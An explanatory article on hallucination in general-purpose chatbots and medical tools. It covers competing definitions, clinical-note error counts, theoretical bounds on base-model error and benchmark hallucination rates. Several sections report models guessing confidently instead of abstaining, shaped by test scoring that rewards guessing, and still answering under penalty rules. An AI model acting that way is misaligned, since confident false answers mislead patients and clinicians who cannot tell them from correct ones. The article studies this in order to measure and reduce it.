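# Hallucination in general-purpose chatbots, and why medicine needs a defined operating domain

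## What a chatbot hallucination is

A chatbot hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by the sources it should rest on. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and their competitors all produce hallucinations in the same fluent, confident prose as their correct answers, so a reader who does not already know the subject often cannot tell them apart. Hallucinations do little harm in many uses, such as finding ideas for a wedding speech, where the user can discard the bad ones. But someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may act on a wrong answer and be injured.

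The part of a chatbot that writes the answers is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to predict what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the conversation so far, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, usually one of the likeliest, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. After the words "the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes is", a good model gives "metformin" a high probability and "aspirin" a very low one, because of the patterns in its training text. For a question q, the probability of a whole answer of n tokens is the product of these steps:

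P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the likelihood of one more token. None of them measures whether the finished sentence is true.

Likely statements are often true, which is why chatbots are useful. But *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) warns that the difference between likely and true matters most in fields like medicine and law, where rare cases are so important. All five authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Newer chatbots also search the web or work through a problem at length before they reply, but they write the reply in the same way. Because choosing each token usually involves some chance, the same question can get different answers.

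A chatbot is general-purpose when its maker offers it for any subject, so the same program drafts cover letters, repairs spreadsheets and answers questions about chest pain. An operational design domain, or operating domain, is the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work properly. The term comes from self-driving cars, where the conditions include road type, speed and weather.

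### Three ways of defining it

Specialists disagree on what counts as a hallucination, which affects the hallucination rates they report. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim et al., 2025) includes any output that is "factually incorrect, logically inconsistent, or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence", if the fault could alter a clinical decision. Under this definition, a chatbot that gives the wrong year for the discovery of insulin has made an error but probably not a medical hallucination, since no treatment depends on the date.

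In other respects the definition is very wide. Kim and colleagues' examples include an invented drug called "Penmerol", a clinical trial that never took place, amoxicillin for a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy, and the claim that lung infections are the main cause of heart failure. The first two are inventions, as most people would expect from the word, but the other two are closer to carelessness and bad reasoning. Physicians audited the hallucinations that remained after the team had tried to reduce them, and traced 64 to 72% to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than gaps in knowledge. A hallucination rate under this definition is therefore close to an ordinary rate of clinically significant mistakes.

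The FDA researchers Granstedt and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible error. It is "impactful" if it makes the device perform worse at its task and "benign" if it has no significant effect. Errors that are obvious, and that an expert can trace to a known weakness of the device, are not hallucinations. They illustrate this with two flawed CT scans, and either error could affect care. The first scan has streaks because the scanner covered too narrow an angle. This is not a hallucination, because anyone trained to read scans sees the streaks at once. The second is a hallucination, because software that sharpened a low-resolution image added two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features that the patient does not have, and the error is noticeable only when the scan is compared with a full-quality image.

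Singling out plausible errors is useful because they get past the people whose job is to catch errors. A device that makes fewer serious mistakes than its predecessor could still leave patients worse off if the remaining mistakes are harder to see. But plausibility depends on who is looking and for what purpose. "Penmerol" might fool a patient but probably not a pharmacist, so the same output would be a hallucination for one and a plain error for the other. Granstedt and colleagues accept this and suggest that studies could find the threshold for a particular use. That seems feasible for a product with a known set of users, but much less so for a general-purpose chatbot, whose users include both the patient and the pharmacist.

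A third approach sorts errors by what they conflict with. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) sets out the usual technical terms. A *factuality* hallucination is a false claim about the world, whatever input the model was given. A *faithfulness* hallucination is an output inconsistent with the supplied source, even if it is true. An older pair of terms subdivides faithfulness hallucinations. According to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), an *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source document, while an *extrinsic* one adds material that nobody can verify against it.

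The meanings of these terms have also shifted. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a standard test) for hallucination, uses "extrinsic" for output inconsistent with the model's training data, and does not count falsehood alone as hallucination. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might answer that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. By late 2024 that is false, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it matches the training data. If a user supplies a document that wrongly places the 2024 Games somewhere other than Paris, and asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

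There is a decent argument for defining hallucination by inconsistency with the input or training data rather than by falsehood. To judge truth, a tester needs an outside authority, which can be hard to find and is sometimes controversial, whereas the input and the training data are fixed texts. The remedies also differ, because making a model decline questions when its confidence is low reduces hallucination without adding to the facts it can supply. But outsiders rarely have the training data. Bang and colleagues have to assume that it includes Wikipedia, and to test models on things it doesn't cover, they ask about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, which one model described. In medicine, the more basic problem is that a wrong dose can harm a patient even if it matches the training data.

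*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) argues instead that the faithfulness/factuality split confuses where an error comes from with how testers check for it. A model that misreads a correct guideline it was given may produce a sentence that is both false and unfaithful, and neither label explains what went wrong. The labels are still useful for interpreting results, because the choice of definition directly affects what a benchmark measures (*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, 2026). Two tests that use different definitions can therefore correctly report very different "hallucination rates" for the same model.

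For medical use, it seems best to combine all three definitions. The combined definition would take plausibility from the FDA researchers and include both output that is false about the world and output that is unfaithful to its source. Severity works better as a separate label than as part of the definition, since harmless errors are worth counting too. A *major* hallucination is one that could change a clinical decision, and all others are minor.

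### Five hard cases

The definitions differ on cases that come up routinely in clinical work. The table applies each definition as written. The source papers classify only some of these cases, so several entries are interpretations.

| Case | Kim and colleagues | Granstedt and colleagues | False about the world? | Unfaithful to the source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true statement that the source does not support | Rarely a hallucination | Only if the source counts as the truth | No | Yes |
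| "No asbestos exposure", when nobody asked | Yes | Yes, if it is wrong | Unknown | Yes |
| An omission | No | The wording allows it | No | Not in the usual sense |
| An outdated guideline, quoted correctly as current advice | Yes, if it could change a decision | Yes | Yes | No, if the old guideline is the source |
| A correct answer outside the product's scope | No | No | No | Only if it also departs from its sources |

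Abridge, a company that sells software for writing clinical notes, gives an example of a true but unsupported statement. A doctor and a patient discuss continuing the patient's metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar. The generated note mentions "diabetes", which neither of them mentioned. The inference is probably correct, but doctors prescribe metformin for other conditions too, and a diagnosis in a medical record tends to stay there. If the task was to record the conversation, the unsupported word counts as a hallucination, though probably a minor one if the patient does have diabetes.

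Paraphrases can also count as hallucinations if the same test is applied strictly. In one example from Kim and colleagues' paper, a patient's record noted that she denied having edema, which is swelling caused by trapped fluid, and the model wrote that she denied *leg* swelling. The paper lists this as a hallucinated symptom because edema can affect any part of the body. Some clinicians would surely accept it as a fair paraphrase. Any hallucination rate for summaries depends on many small judgments like this one.

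The asbestos case is more serious. It comes from tests of a note-taking product in the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices. A draft note described the patient's previous work as a desk job with "no known chemical or asbestos exposure", but nothing in the transcript supported that. The statement may well be true, as it is for most people with desk jobs, which is presumably why a model would generate it. But a later reader can't tell whether the patient denied exposure or the doctor never asked. An automated check in the tests flagged the sentence because it could steer clinicians away from diagnosing an occupational lung disease in a patient with suspected lung scarring. Comparing the note with the conversation reveals the problem immediately, even though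 no one knows whether the patient was exposed.

An omission is relevant information left out, or an answer withheld although the source contains it. Leaving a penicillin allergy out of a summary is an omission, while writing "no known allergies" is a hallucination, though both can lead to the same prescription. Granstedt and colleagues' wording could arguably cover both, since a summary without the allergy looks complete and is to that extent a plausible error, but nearly everyone who counts these errors counts them separately. Counting them separately is useful because one can rise as the other falls. For example, a system that refuses every question never hallucinates, but it withholds every answer. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* summarises a workshop the regulator held in February 2025, where participants compared this trade-off to the one between false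 positives and false negatives in a diagnostic test. They thought that missing information could be as harmful as false information, particularly when the clinician doesn't know anything is missing.

A chatbot may accurately quote a guideline that newer advice has replaced. Bang and colleagues would not call this a hallucination, because the answer matches the training data, but Kim and colleagues make outdated references one of their five main categories. Whether the answer is a hallucination depends on what it claims. "The 2015 guideline recommended this drug" can remain true after the recommendation changes, while "The recommended treatment is this drug" becomes false. A medical answer should rest on the guidance in force, and a patient will normally take it as a claim about the present, so an old recommendation offered as current should count as a hallucination.

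The last case is a correct answer to a question that the product was never meant to take. Participants in the February 2025 workshop used "faithfulness hallucination" for output that is accurate but outside the system's intended scope or training data, which they saw as a sign that the LLM had fallen back on its general knowledge. In technical usage, the term usually means output that is inconsistent with a supplied source, regardless of the product's scope. A tool that should answer only from a set of national guidelines but gives a correct answer from somewhere else fits both definitions. But a note-writing tool that suggests a correct diagnosis, fully consistent with the transcript, has not contradicted or invented anything. "Out of scope" describes this better than "hallucination", because the tool has done a job that nobody checked it could do.

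An answer can be out of scope only if the product has a defined scope. In medical device law, that scope is the intended purpose, which is the maker's statement of what the product does, for whom and in what setting. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* adds that the intended purpose covers how the outputs should influence decisions. A general-purpose chatbot has no such statement for its medical answers, so they can be false or unsupported but not out of scope.

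### Counting hallucinations in clinical notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful worked example of counting hallucinations. Its framework, CREOLA (Clinical Review of LLMs and AI), assesses notes that an LLM writes from the transcript of a consultation. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a company that sells a tool for writing such notes. They ran 18 experiments with 25 primary care consultations each, producing 450 pairs of transcript and note, and recruited 50 doctors to check them.

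Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and marked it as a hallucination if the transcript contained no evidence for it. They also checked the transcript against the note and marked each clinically relevant sentence that the note had missed as an omission. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. A senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled disagreements. For major errors, the team also estimated how likely the error was and how bad the consequences could be, on a scale adapted from medical device safety that runs from minor upset to multiple deaths.

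Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, and 84 of those (44%) were major. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes omitted 1,712 (3.45%), and 286 of those (16.7%) were major. Asgari and colleagues divide the hallucinations into four types. Fabrications, which had no basis in the transcript, accounted for 82, and 56 were negations of clinically relevant facts. Another 33 mixed unrelated topics, and 20 gave a condition a cause that nobody in the consultation had stated. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the section that lists next steps for colleagues and patients.

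The two rates have different denominators, since hallucinations are counted as a share of the note and omissions as a share of the much longer transcript. As Asgari and colleagues emphasise, a hallucination was far more likely to be major than an omission was, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A note averaged about 29 sentences, so a hallucination rate of 1.47% comes to roughly two hallucinated sentences for every five notes, about one of them major. The difference between per-sentence and per-note rates is even clearer in later tests of the same company's product, described in the MHRA report. With the product's safety checks off, an automated judge rated an average of 2.9% of the text segments in a real note as unsupported in a way that might affect a clinical decision, yet 39% of the notes had at least one such segment. Doctors sign whole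 notes, so the share of notes affected is probably closer to what a clinic would want to know.

The pooled rates also hide large differences between experiments. In one, the software first broke the transcript into a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list. It produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions in 25 notes. A structured prompt without that step produced 4 and 24. A revised prompt, with detailed instructions on style and on what to write when information was missing, produced 1 and 10. All three experiments used the same June 2023 version of GPT-4. A hallucination rate therefore depends on the combination of model, instructions and task. The 1.47% figure can't be assumed to hold for another product or for today's much stronger models, though the study's method is still useful.

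In a further experiment, clinicians at the company wrote their own notes from the transcripts, and these went through the same review. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions, so people evidently also write sentences that the record does not support.

Others have since adopted CREOLA's distinction between major and minor hallucinations, including participants in the MHRA's programme, who used it to test a tool that answers questions about clinical guidelines. It is close to the FDA researchers' distinction between impactful and benign hallucinations, and it has the same weakness, which is that reviewers can only grade a hallucination for the uses they foresee. Granstedt and colleagues point out that a benign hallucination can become impactful if someone later relies on it for a decision about care. For example, an invented detail about a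 patient's old job may be minor in a note about a sprained ankle but become major five years later, when a doctor is looking for the cause of the patient's cough.

### The dispute over the word

Many people dislike the term because to hallucinate is to perceive something that is not there, and an LLM perceives nothing. Some doctors also object that it turns a psychiatric symptom into a term of abuse for software, which does not help patients who have the symptom. The usual alternative is "confabulation", the neurologists' word for filling gaps in memory with invented material without intending to deceive. It suits non-existent references and imaginary drugs well, but it also describes something that happens to people, and it has not made usage consistent. The charity Patient Safety Learning treats hallucinations, confabulations and omissions as three separate things, and uses "hallucination"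 only for content that is entirely made up, a much narrower category than CREOLA's.

In their 2024 paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed calling chatbot falsehoods "bullshit" instead of "hallucinations". They use the word in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. In their view, a chatbot that gets a fact wrong has not misperceived anything, because it was never trying to convey information. It produces true and false sentences in the same way.

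The choice of word mostly affects what kind of remedy people expect. "Hallucination" suggests an occasional lapse in a system that otherwise works properly, which engineers might find and repair. If the same process produces both true and false sentences, there may be no separate fault to repair, and people must rely more on checks outside the model and on limits to its use. That seems right, but it doesn't mean the error rate is fixed. In the CREOLA experiments, changes to the prompt and workflow alone moved the number of major hallucinations between 25 and 1 in sets of 25 notes, with no change in the model's supposed indifference to truth. Using the word "hallucination" also doesn't commit anyone to expecting a complete cure. Granstedt and colleagues use it and still conclude that no method can remove hallucination entirely.

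## Why a chatbot guesses instead of saying it does not know

A language model can answer "I don't know", but it often gives a specific wrong answer instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for first author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

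Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Kalai and colleagues trace answers like these to the two stages of building a chatbot. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection, and the result is a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant and often try to reduce hallucinations. They argue that pretraining produces false statements for ordinary statistical reasons, and that post-training fails to remove them because the usual tests reward guessing.

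### Why training on text leads to errors

The argument about pretraining is that generating valid statements is in a sense harder than judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that generates only valid statements must give invalid ones almost no probability, so anyone could use its probabilities to judge statements. If the training text has too little information to judge some statements, a model that imitates the text will therefore tend to generate false ones.

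The plausible statements on a subject form two sets, the valid statements V and the errors E, which contain |V| and |E| statements. The theorem assumes that the training text contains only valid statements. Real text also contains mistakes that a model can copy, so real error rates are probably higher.

Now imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn with the same frequencies as the training text, and half are errors picked at random from E. To use the language model as a judge, label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. For any base model, Kalai and colleagues prove that

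err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement generated by the model is false.
- m is the share of the test items that the model, used as a judge, labels wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to errors, which is small when a question has many possible wrong answers.
- δ (delta) measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total that those statements have in the training distribution.

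If the judge labels a false statement valid, the model gives that statement a probability above the threshold of 1/|E| and will generate it at least that often. If the judge labels true statements invalid, their probabilities are too low. A calibrated model gives everything below the threshold the same total probability as the training distribution does. True statements can take up only a little of that total, at most |V|/|E|, since each of them is below the threshold, so the rest must fall on false statements. The factor of 2 arises because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

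An invented town of 1,000 people shows the size of the effect. Each resident's birthday is equally likely to come up. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays, but the other 200 never appeared in the text it trained on. There are 1,000 true statements of the form "this person was born on this date", and 364,000 false ones. The model gives each of the 800 birthdays it has learned a probability of 1/1,000. It also gives each of the other 200 people a total of 1/1,000, but with nothing to favour one date over another, it spreads that evenly over the year, at 1/365,000 per date. This is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the judge labels every statement about those 200 people invalid, including the 200 true ones. They make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so m is 0.10. The model is perfectly calibrated, so δ is 0, and the bound is

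err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 1,000/364,000 − 0 ≈ 0.197

In fact the model generates a false birthday 19.9% of the time, so in this case the bound is almost exact.

If the model instead produced "I don't know" whenever it would have named one of those 200 people, it would make no false statements. The theorem allows this because the model would be giving a fifth of its probability to a sentence that the training text does not contain, so δ would rise to 0.2 and the bound would fall to zero. But pretraining pushes the model away from that solution. The standard training objective penalises a model for giving low probability to the training text, and Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is not zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would reduce the penalty. Training therefore tends to produce calibrated base models, which make errors.

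### Facts that appear only once

A method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 can be used to estimate how much a model has not seen. The chance that the next observation will be something new is roughly the share of past observations that were of things seen exactly once. A birdwatcher who has seen most of her species only once should expect new ones on her next walk, while someone who keeps seeing the same ten species has probably seen nearly all there are.

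Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first applied this to language models. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which no pattern predicts. Einstein's birthday appears in many places, and large models seldom get it wrong, but an obituary may be the only text that gives a less famous person's. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The later paper extends the result to models that respond to questions and can answer "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

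err ≥ s − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them that answer a question that appears nowhere else in the training data. |E_c| is the number of possible wrong answers for the question that has the fewest. If there are 100 million birthday statements and 20 million of them are about people mentioned only once, s is 0.2. The two correction terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, so a calibrated model errs at least 18% of the time. With only 10,000 statements, the correction for sample size alone would be 0.90, and the theorem would give no information. The paper also describes a calibrated method with an error rate close to s, so no one could prove a much higher minimum.

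The bound uses the facts that appear only once in the training text to estimate how many other facts are missing from it. It would still hold if a model memorised all the facts that appear once.

Doses for rare drug combinations may be a medical example. Suppose that the right dose adjustments for pairs of interacting drugs were arbitrary, and that 20% of the statements about them in the training text concerned a pair that appears only once. A calibrated base model would then give a wrong adjustment for roughly 20% of such questions, provided that users asked about each pair as often as the text discusses it. Patients with unusual combinations of illnesses might ask about rare pairs more often than that. But drug interactions are much less arbitrary than birthdays. Drugs that block the same liver enzyme tend to cause similar problems, so a good model can work out many interactions it has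 never read about.

A yes-or-no question such as "Can I take these two together?" has only one wrong answer, so the term 2/|E_c| equals 2 and the bound no longer constrains the error rate. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions, but it depends on how well that type of model can separate right answers from wrong ones, not on how often a fact appears.

Missing facts are only one source of error. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The information was in the question, but the model processes the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem before answering, spelled the word out and counted one. Similar reasoning failures cause many medical errors, and more facts would not fix them.

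### How tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say it doesn't know when it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to do so because of how the field grades models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

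The effect adds up over a whole test. Imagine two models with identical knowledge taking a test of 1,000 questions, 700 of which both can answer. On the other 300, one model abstains, meaning it declines to answer because it lacks grounds or confidence. The other always guesses and is right a fifth of the time.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with one point off per error |
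|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 700 | 0 | 300 | 700 | 700 |
| Always guesses | 760 | 240 | 0 | 760 | 520 |

The usual scoring method ranks the model with 240 false answers above the one with none, so a developer who relied on it would release the model that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though under its grading guide "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. The researchers therefore doubt that another specialised hallucination test would help much, since developers would still optimise for the others. They want the main benchmarks to deduct points for wrong answers and to state in the instructions how confident a model should be before it answers. Some human exams have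 long deducted points this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

Vempala (2025), one of the authors, also claims in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading destroys the calibration a model acquired in pretraining. OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 are consistent with this claim. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less closely afterwards.

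Benchmarks do reward guessing, but the evidence that this explains how today's chatbots behave is indirect. The paper surveys how benchmarks award points but does not report an experiment in which a model developed under different scoring hallucinated less. Developers may also prefer a model that answers because a customer who keeps getting "I don't know" may try a competitor, and changing the benchmarks would not remove that motive.

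### What the theorem leaves open

Kalai and colleagues state in a subheading that "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", although people often cite their work as proof that hallucination is inevitable in general. Their counterexample is a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It can answer questions such as what the chemical symbol for gold is or what 3 + 8 equals, and it responds "I don't know" to anything it can't look up or calculate. The program never hallucinates, but it would be nearly useless as a chatbot.

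That program gives up breadth. Kalai and colleagues also cite other researchers' theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A system that covers less can therefore avoid errors that a general-purpose chatbot cannot, but only if it abstains from questions outside its coverage.

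Bhavsar, in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate?*, accepts the theory's mathematics but doubts that it matters much in practice, because developers are already working around the limits. They use step-by-step reasoning and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching passages from a chosen collection and having the model answer from them. The paper that presents the theory anticipates this objection. It agrees that searching reduces hallucinations, but notes that the usual grading still rewards a guess whenever a search fails to settle the question. Both points seem right. Retrieval reduces the number of questions on which a model has no information, but does not determine whether it guesses on the rest. In medicine, those remaining questions would probably include many of the rare cases.

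Bhavsar also says the paper claims that models will state falsehoods "even with perfect training data and infinite compute". That is too strong if the perfect data is also unlimited, because under the paper's assumptions a base model that matched the training distribution exactly would make no errors. Kalai and colleagues set this possibility aside because it would take a prohibitive amount of data.

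Another limitation is that neither Kalai and Vempala's original framework nor the 2025 paper covers a chatbot that faithfully repeats a withdrawn guideline. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the original framework defines a "fact" as any statement that the source of the training documents could contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, but its bound assumes that the training text has no errors in it.

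The 2025 paper acknowledges that it also counts every error equally. A biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. The theorem can therefore set a minimum on how often a base model is wrong, but not on how often it produces a major hallucination.

### How often current models guess

Missing knowledge alone does not explain guessing, because models with similar knowledge guess at different rates. The clearest evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from authoritative academic and industry sources. The current version has 3,000 questions, and health is one of its six subject areas. Models answer without web search or other tools, and a grading model marks each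 response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses wrong when it can't give the right answer. This can be very different from the share of all its answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of questions right at maximum effort and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model was wrong on about 12% of the questions. It gave partial answers or refused to answer on the other 9%. Its hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57%. A weaker model that got 40% right and gave wrong answers to a fifth of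 the remaining questions would also be wrong on 12% of the test, but its hallucination rate would be only 20%.

The leading models differ widely on this measure. In the same results, Artificial Analysis reports rates of 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon on medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon on high effort, and about 57% for Fable 5.2. Carbon's 4% rate means that it got at most about 4% of all the questions wrong, a third of the share that Fable 5.2 got wrong, though it also answered fewer correctly.

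A low hallucination rate does not show that a model is good, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. The third-lowest rate in the current results, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards. It is more informative to compare models that differ in how often they guess but not in how much they know. On the original question set, Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 56% of questions correctly and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55%. The successor's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. That is about 16 fewer wrong answers and one fewer right answer per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a similar change between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, with the hallucination rate falling from 92% to 51% without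 any loss of accuracy.

These comparisons show that a developer can substantially reduce a model's guessing with almost no loss of measured knowledge, so how often a chatbot guesses is at least partly a design choice. They don't show what the developers changed or confirm that test scoring caused the earlier guessing.

Companies also choose which rate to publish. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which changed to 2% about three hours later. Artificial Analysis's figure for the same model was 51%, so it and OpenAI were evidently measuring different things.

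Model scoring has begun to change in the way Kalai and colleagues wanted. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its test, it too criticised tests that do not penalise wrong answers. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's overall ranking now also accounts for guessing, with accuracy on AA-Omniscience counting for 10% of a model's score and a low hallucination rate for 5%. The model in the table above that abstains when unsure would earn 12 of those 15 points, and the one that always guesses would earn 7.6. The ranking's coding tests still give no credit to a model that says it cannot solve a problem. The firm reasons that code that might not work can still be useful, whereas a model should never make up a fact.

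## How much error a use can bear

How often a chatbot may be wrong, and how readily it should guess, depend on the use. A chatbot that gets one answer in a hundred wrong would be excellent for suggesting bakery names but dangerous for calculating children's morphine doses.

### From error rate to risk

British law requires makers of medical devices to manage risk throughout a product's life, which they usually do by following the international standard ISO 14971. The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 30 days' illness is then the same risk as a 1 in 100 chance of three days' illness, since both average 0.03 days. But with multiplication, enough mild rashes will equal a death. Many makers instead use a grid of probability and severity, so that they can rule out the gravest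 harms unless they are extremely unlikely.

The probability in this definition is the probability of harm, which can be far lower than the probability of error. For a chatbot, the steps in between look roughly like this:

expected harm = N × P(error) × P(nobody notices in time) × P(harm if nobody notices) × severity

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers in each of two uses and is wrong 1% of the time in both, or 10,000 errors in each. In the first use, people notice 95% of the errors before acting on them and miss 500. In the second, they notice only 20% and miss 8,000. The second use is therefore 16 times as risky, before accounting for how severe the consequences are.

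Participants in the MHRA's February 2025 workshop complained that current risk frameworks do not account for how well users can detect hallucinations. The definition of risk in ISO 14971 can account for this, because an error caught in time does no harm. But detection is difficult to measure. A maker can measure an error rate on its own computers, but it has to watch real users to learn how many errors they miss. The participants warned that even experienced reviewers miss some, and that a tool that is usually right encourages people to stop checking. If a product removes the human reviewer, the probability that nobody notices an error in time may be close to 1.

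The severity of an error depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. A clinic can rebook an appointment that a chatbot put on the wrong day, but no one can take back an injection. Severity also depends on how many people the error reaches. The workshop's example was a false statement made to a large meeting. False entries in medical records can also mislead researchers who use the records years later. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* bases its assessment mainly on the consequences of an error, the reversibility of the decision and the degree of human oversight, rather than on the model's capability. It concludes that the same output may be appropriate in one setting and unacceptable in another.

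### When answering beats abstaining

The same reasoning can be applied to a single answer. Suppose that a right answer is worth B to the user, a wrong one costs H, and abstaining is worth 0. If the probability that the answer is right is p, answering is worth p × B − (1 − p) × H on average. That is better than abstaining when

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, which the table gives for three levels of harm. The last column shows how many test questions in a row a system must answer correctly for a tester to be 95% sure that its accuracy exceeds the threshold.

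| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence threshold | Consecutive right answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| H = B | 0.5 | 5 |
| H = 9B | 0.9 | 29 |
| H = 999B | 0.999 | about 3,000 |

When harm is large, the tolerable error rate is close to B/H, so anyone who underestimates the harm tenfold will accept about ten times as many errors as they should. The threshold applies to each answer, so a low average error rate is not enough. In the bottom row, a model that is right 99% of the time but cannot identify its doubtful answers would leave users worse off than if it never answered, because each answer would be worth, on average, 0.99B − 0.01 × 999B, or about −9B.

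The penalties that Kalai and colleagues want tests to impose follow the same rule. If the instructions ask for a confidence of t, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t). With B equal to one point and H equal to the penalty, H/(H + B) works out to exactly t, so a model that wants the best score should follow the instruction. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3 and 0.9 gives 9. (The 2025 paper lists 2 for 0.75, which seems to be a slip.)

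In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked 4,326 short factual questions and stated the scoring rule with each one, in an equivalent form that gives credit for abstaining. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by refusing every question. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that more than a tenth of the answers a model gave were wrong, although the rule made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence. These models are now a year old and the questions were deliberately obscure. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model will be careful because it has been told the stakes are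 high.

The researchers tested a simple check in which each model answered twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. When the question included no scoring rule, the check removed about 10 right answers and about 19 wrong ones per 100 questions for Gemini 3 Pro. It is therefore worth using when 19H exceeds 10B, that is, when a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right one does good. Someone brainstorming might reasonably turn the check off, but it is hard to think of a medical use where it would not be worthwhile.

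Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would match the harm it does in the real world. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for general tests because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users, so they settle for stated thresholds that may be arbitrary. A chatbot's maker has the same difficulty. Users rarely say how sure they need the chatbot to be, and the same question about a drug might come from a novelist or from a parent holding the bottle. A maker that has decided who will use its product, and for what, can at least estimate B and H.

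The formula changes if abstaining also has a cost, A. Answering is then better when

p > (H − A) / (H + B)

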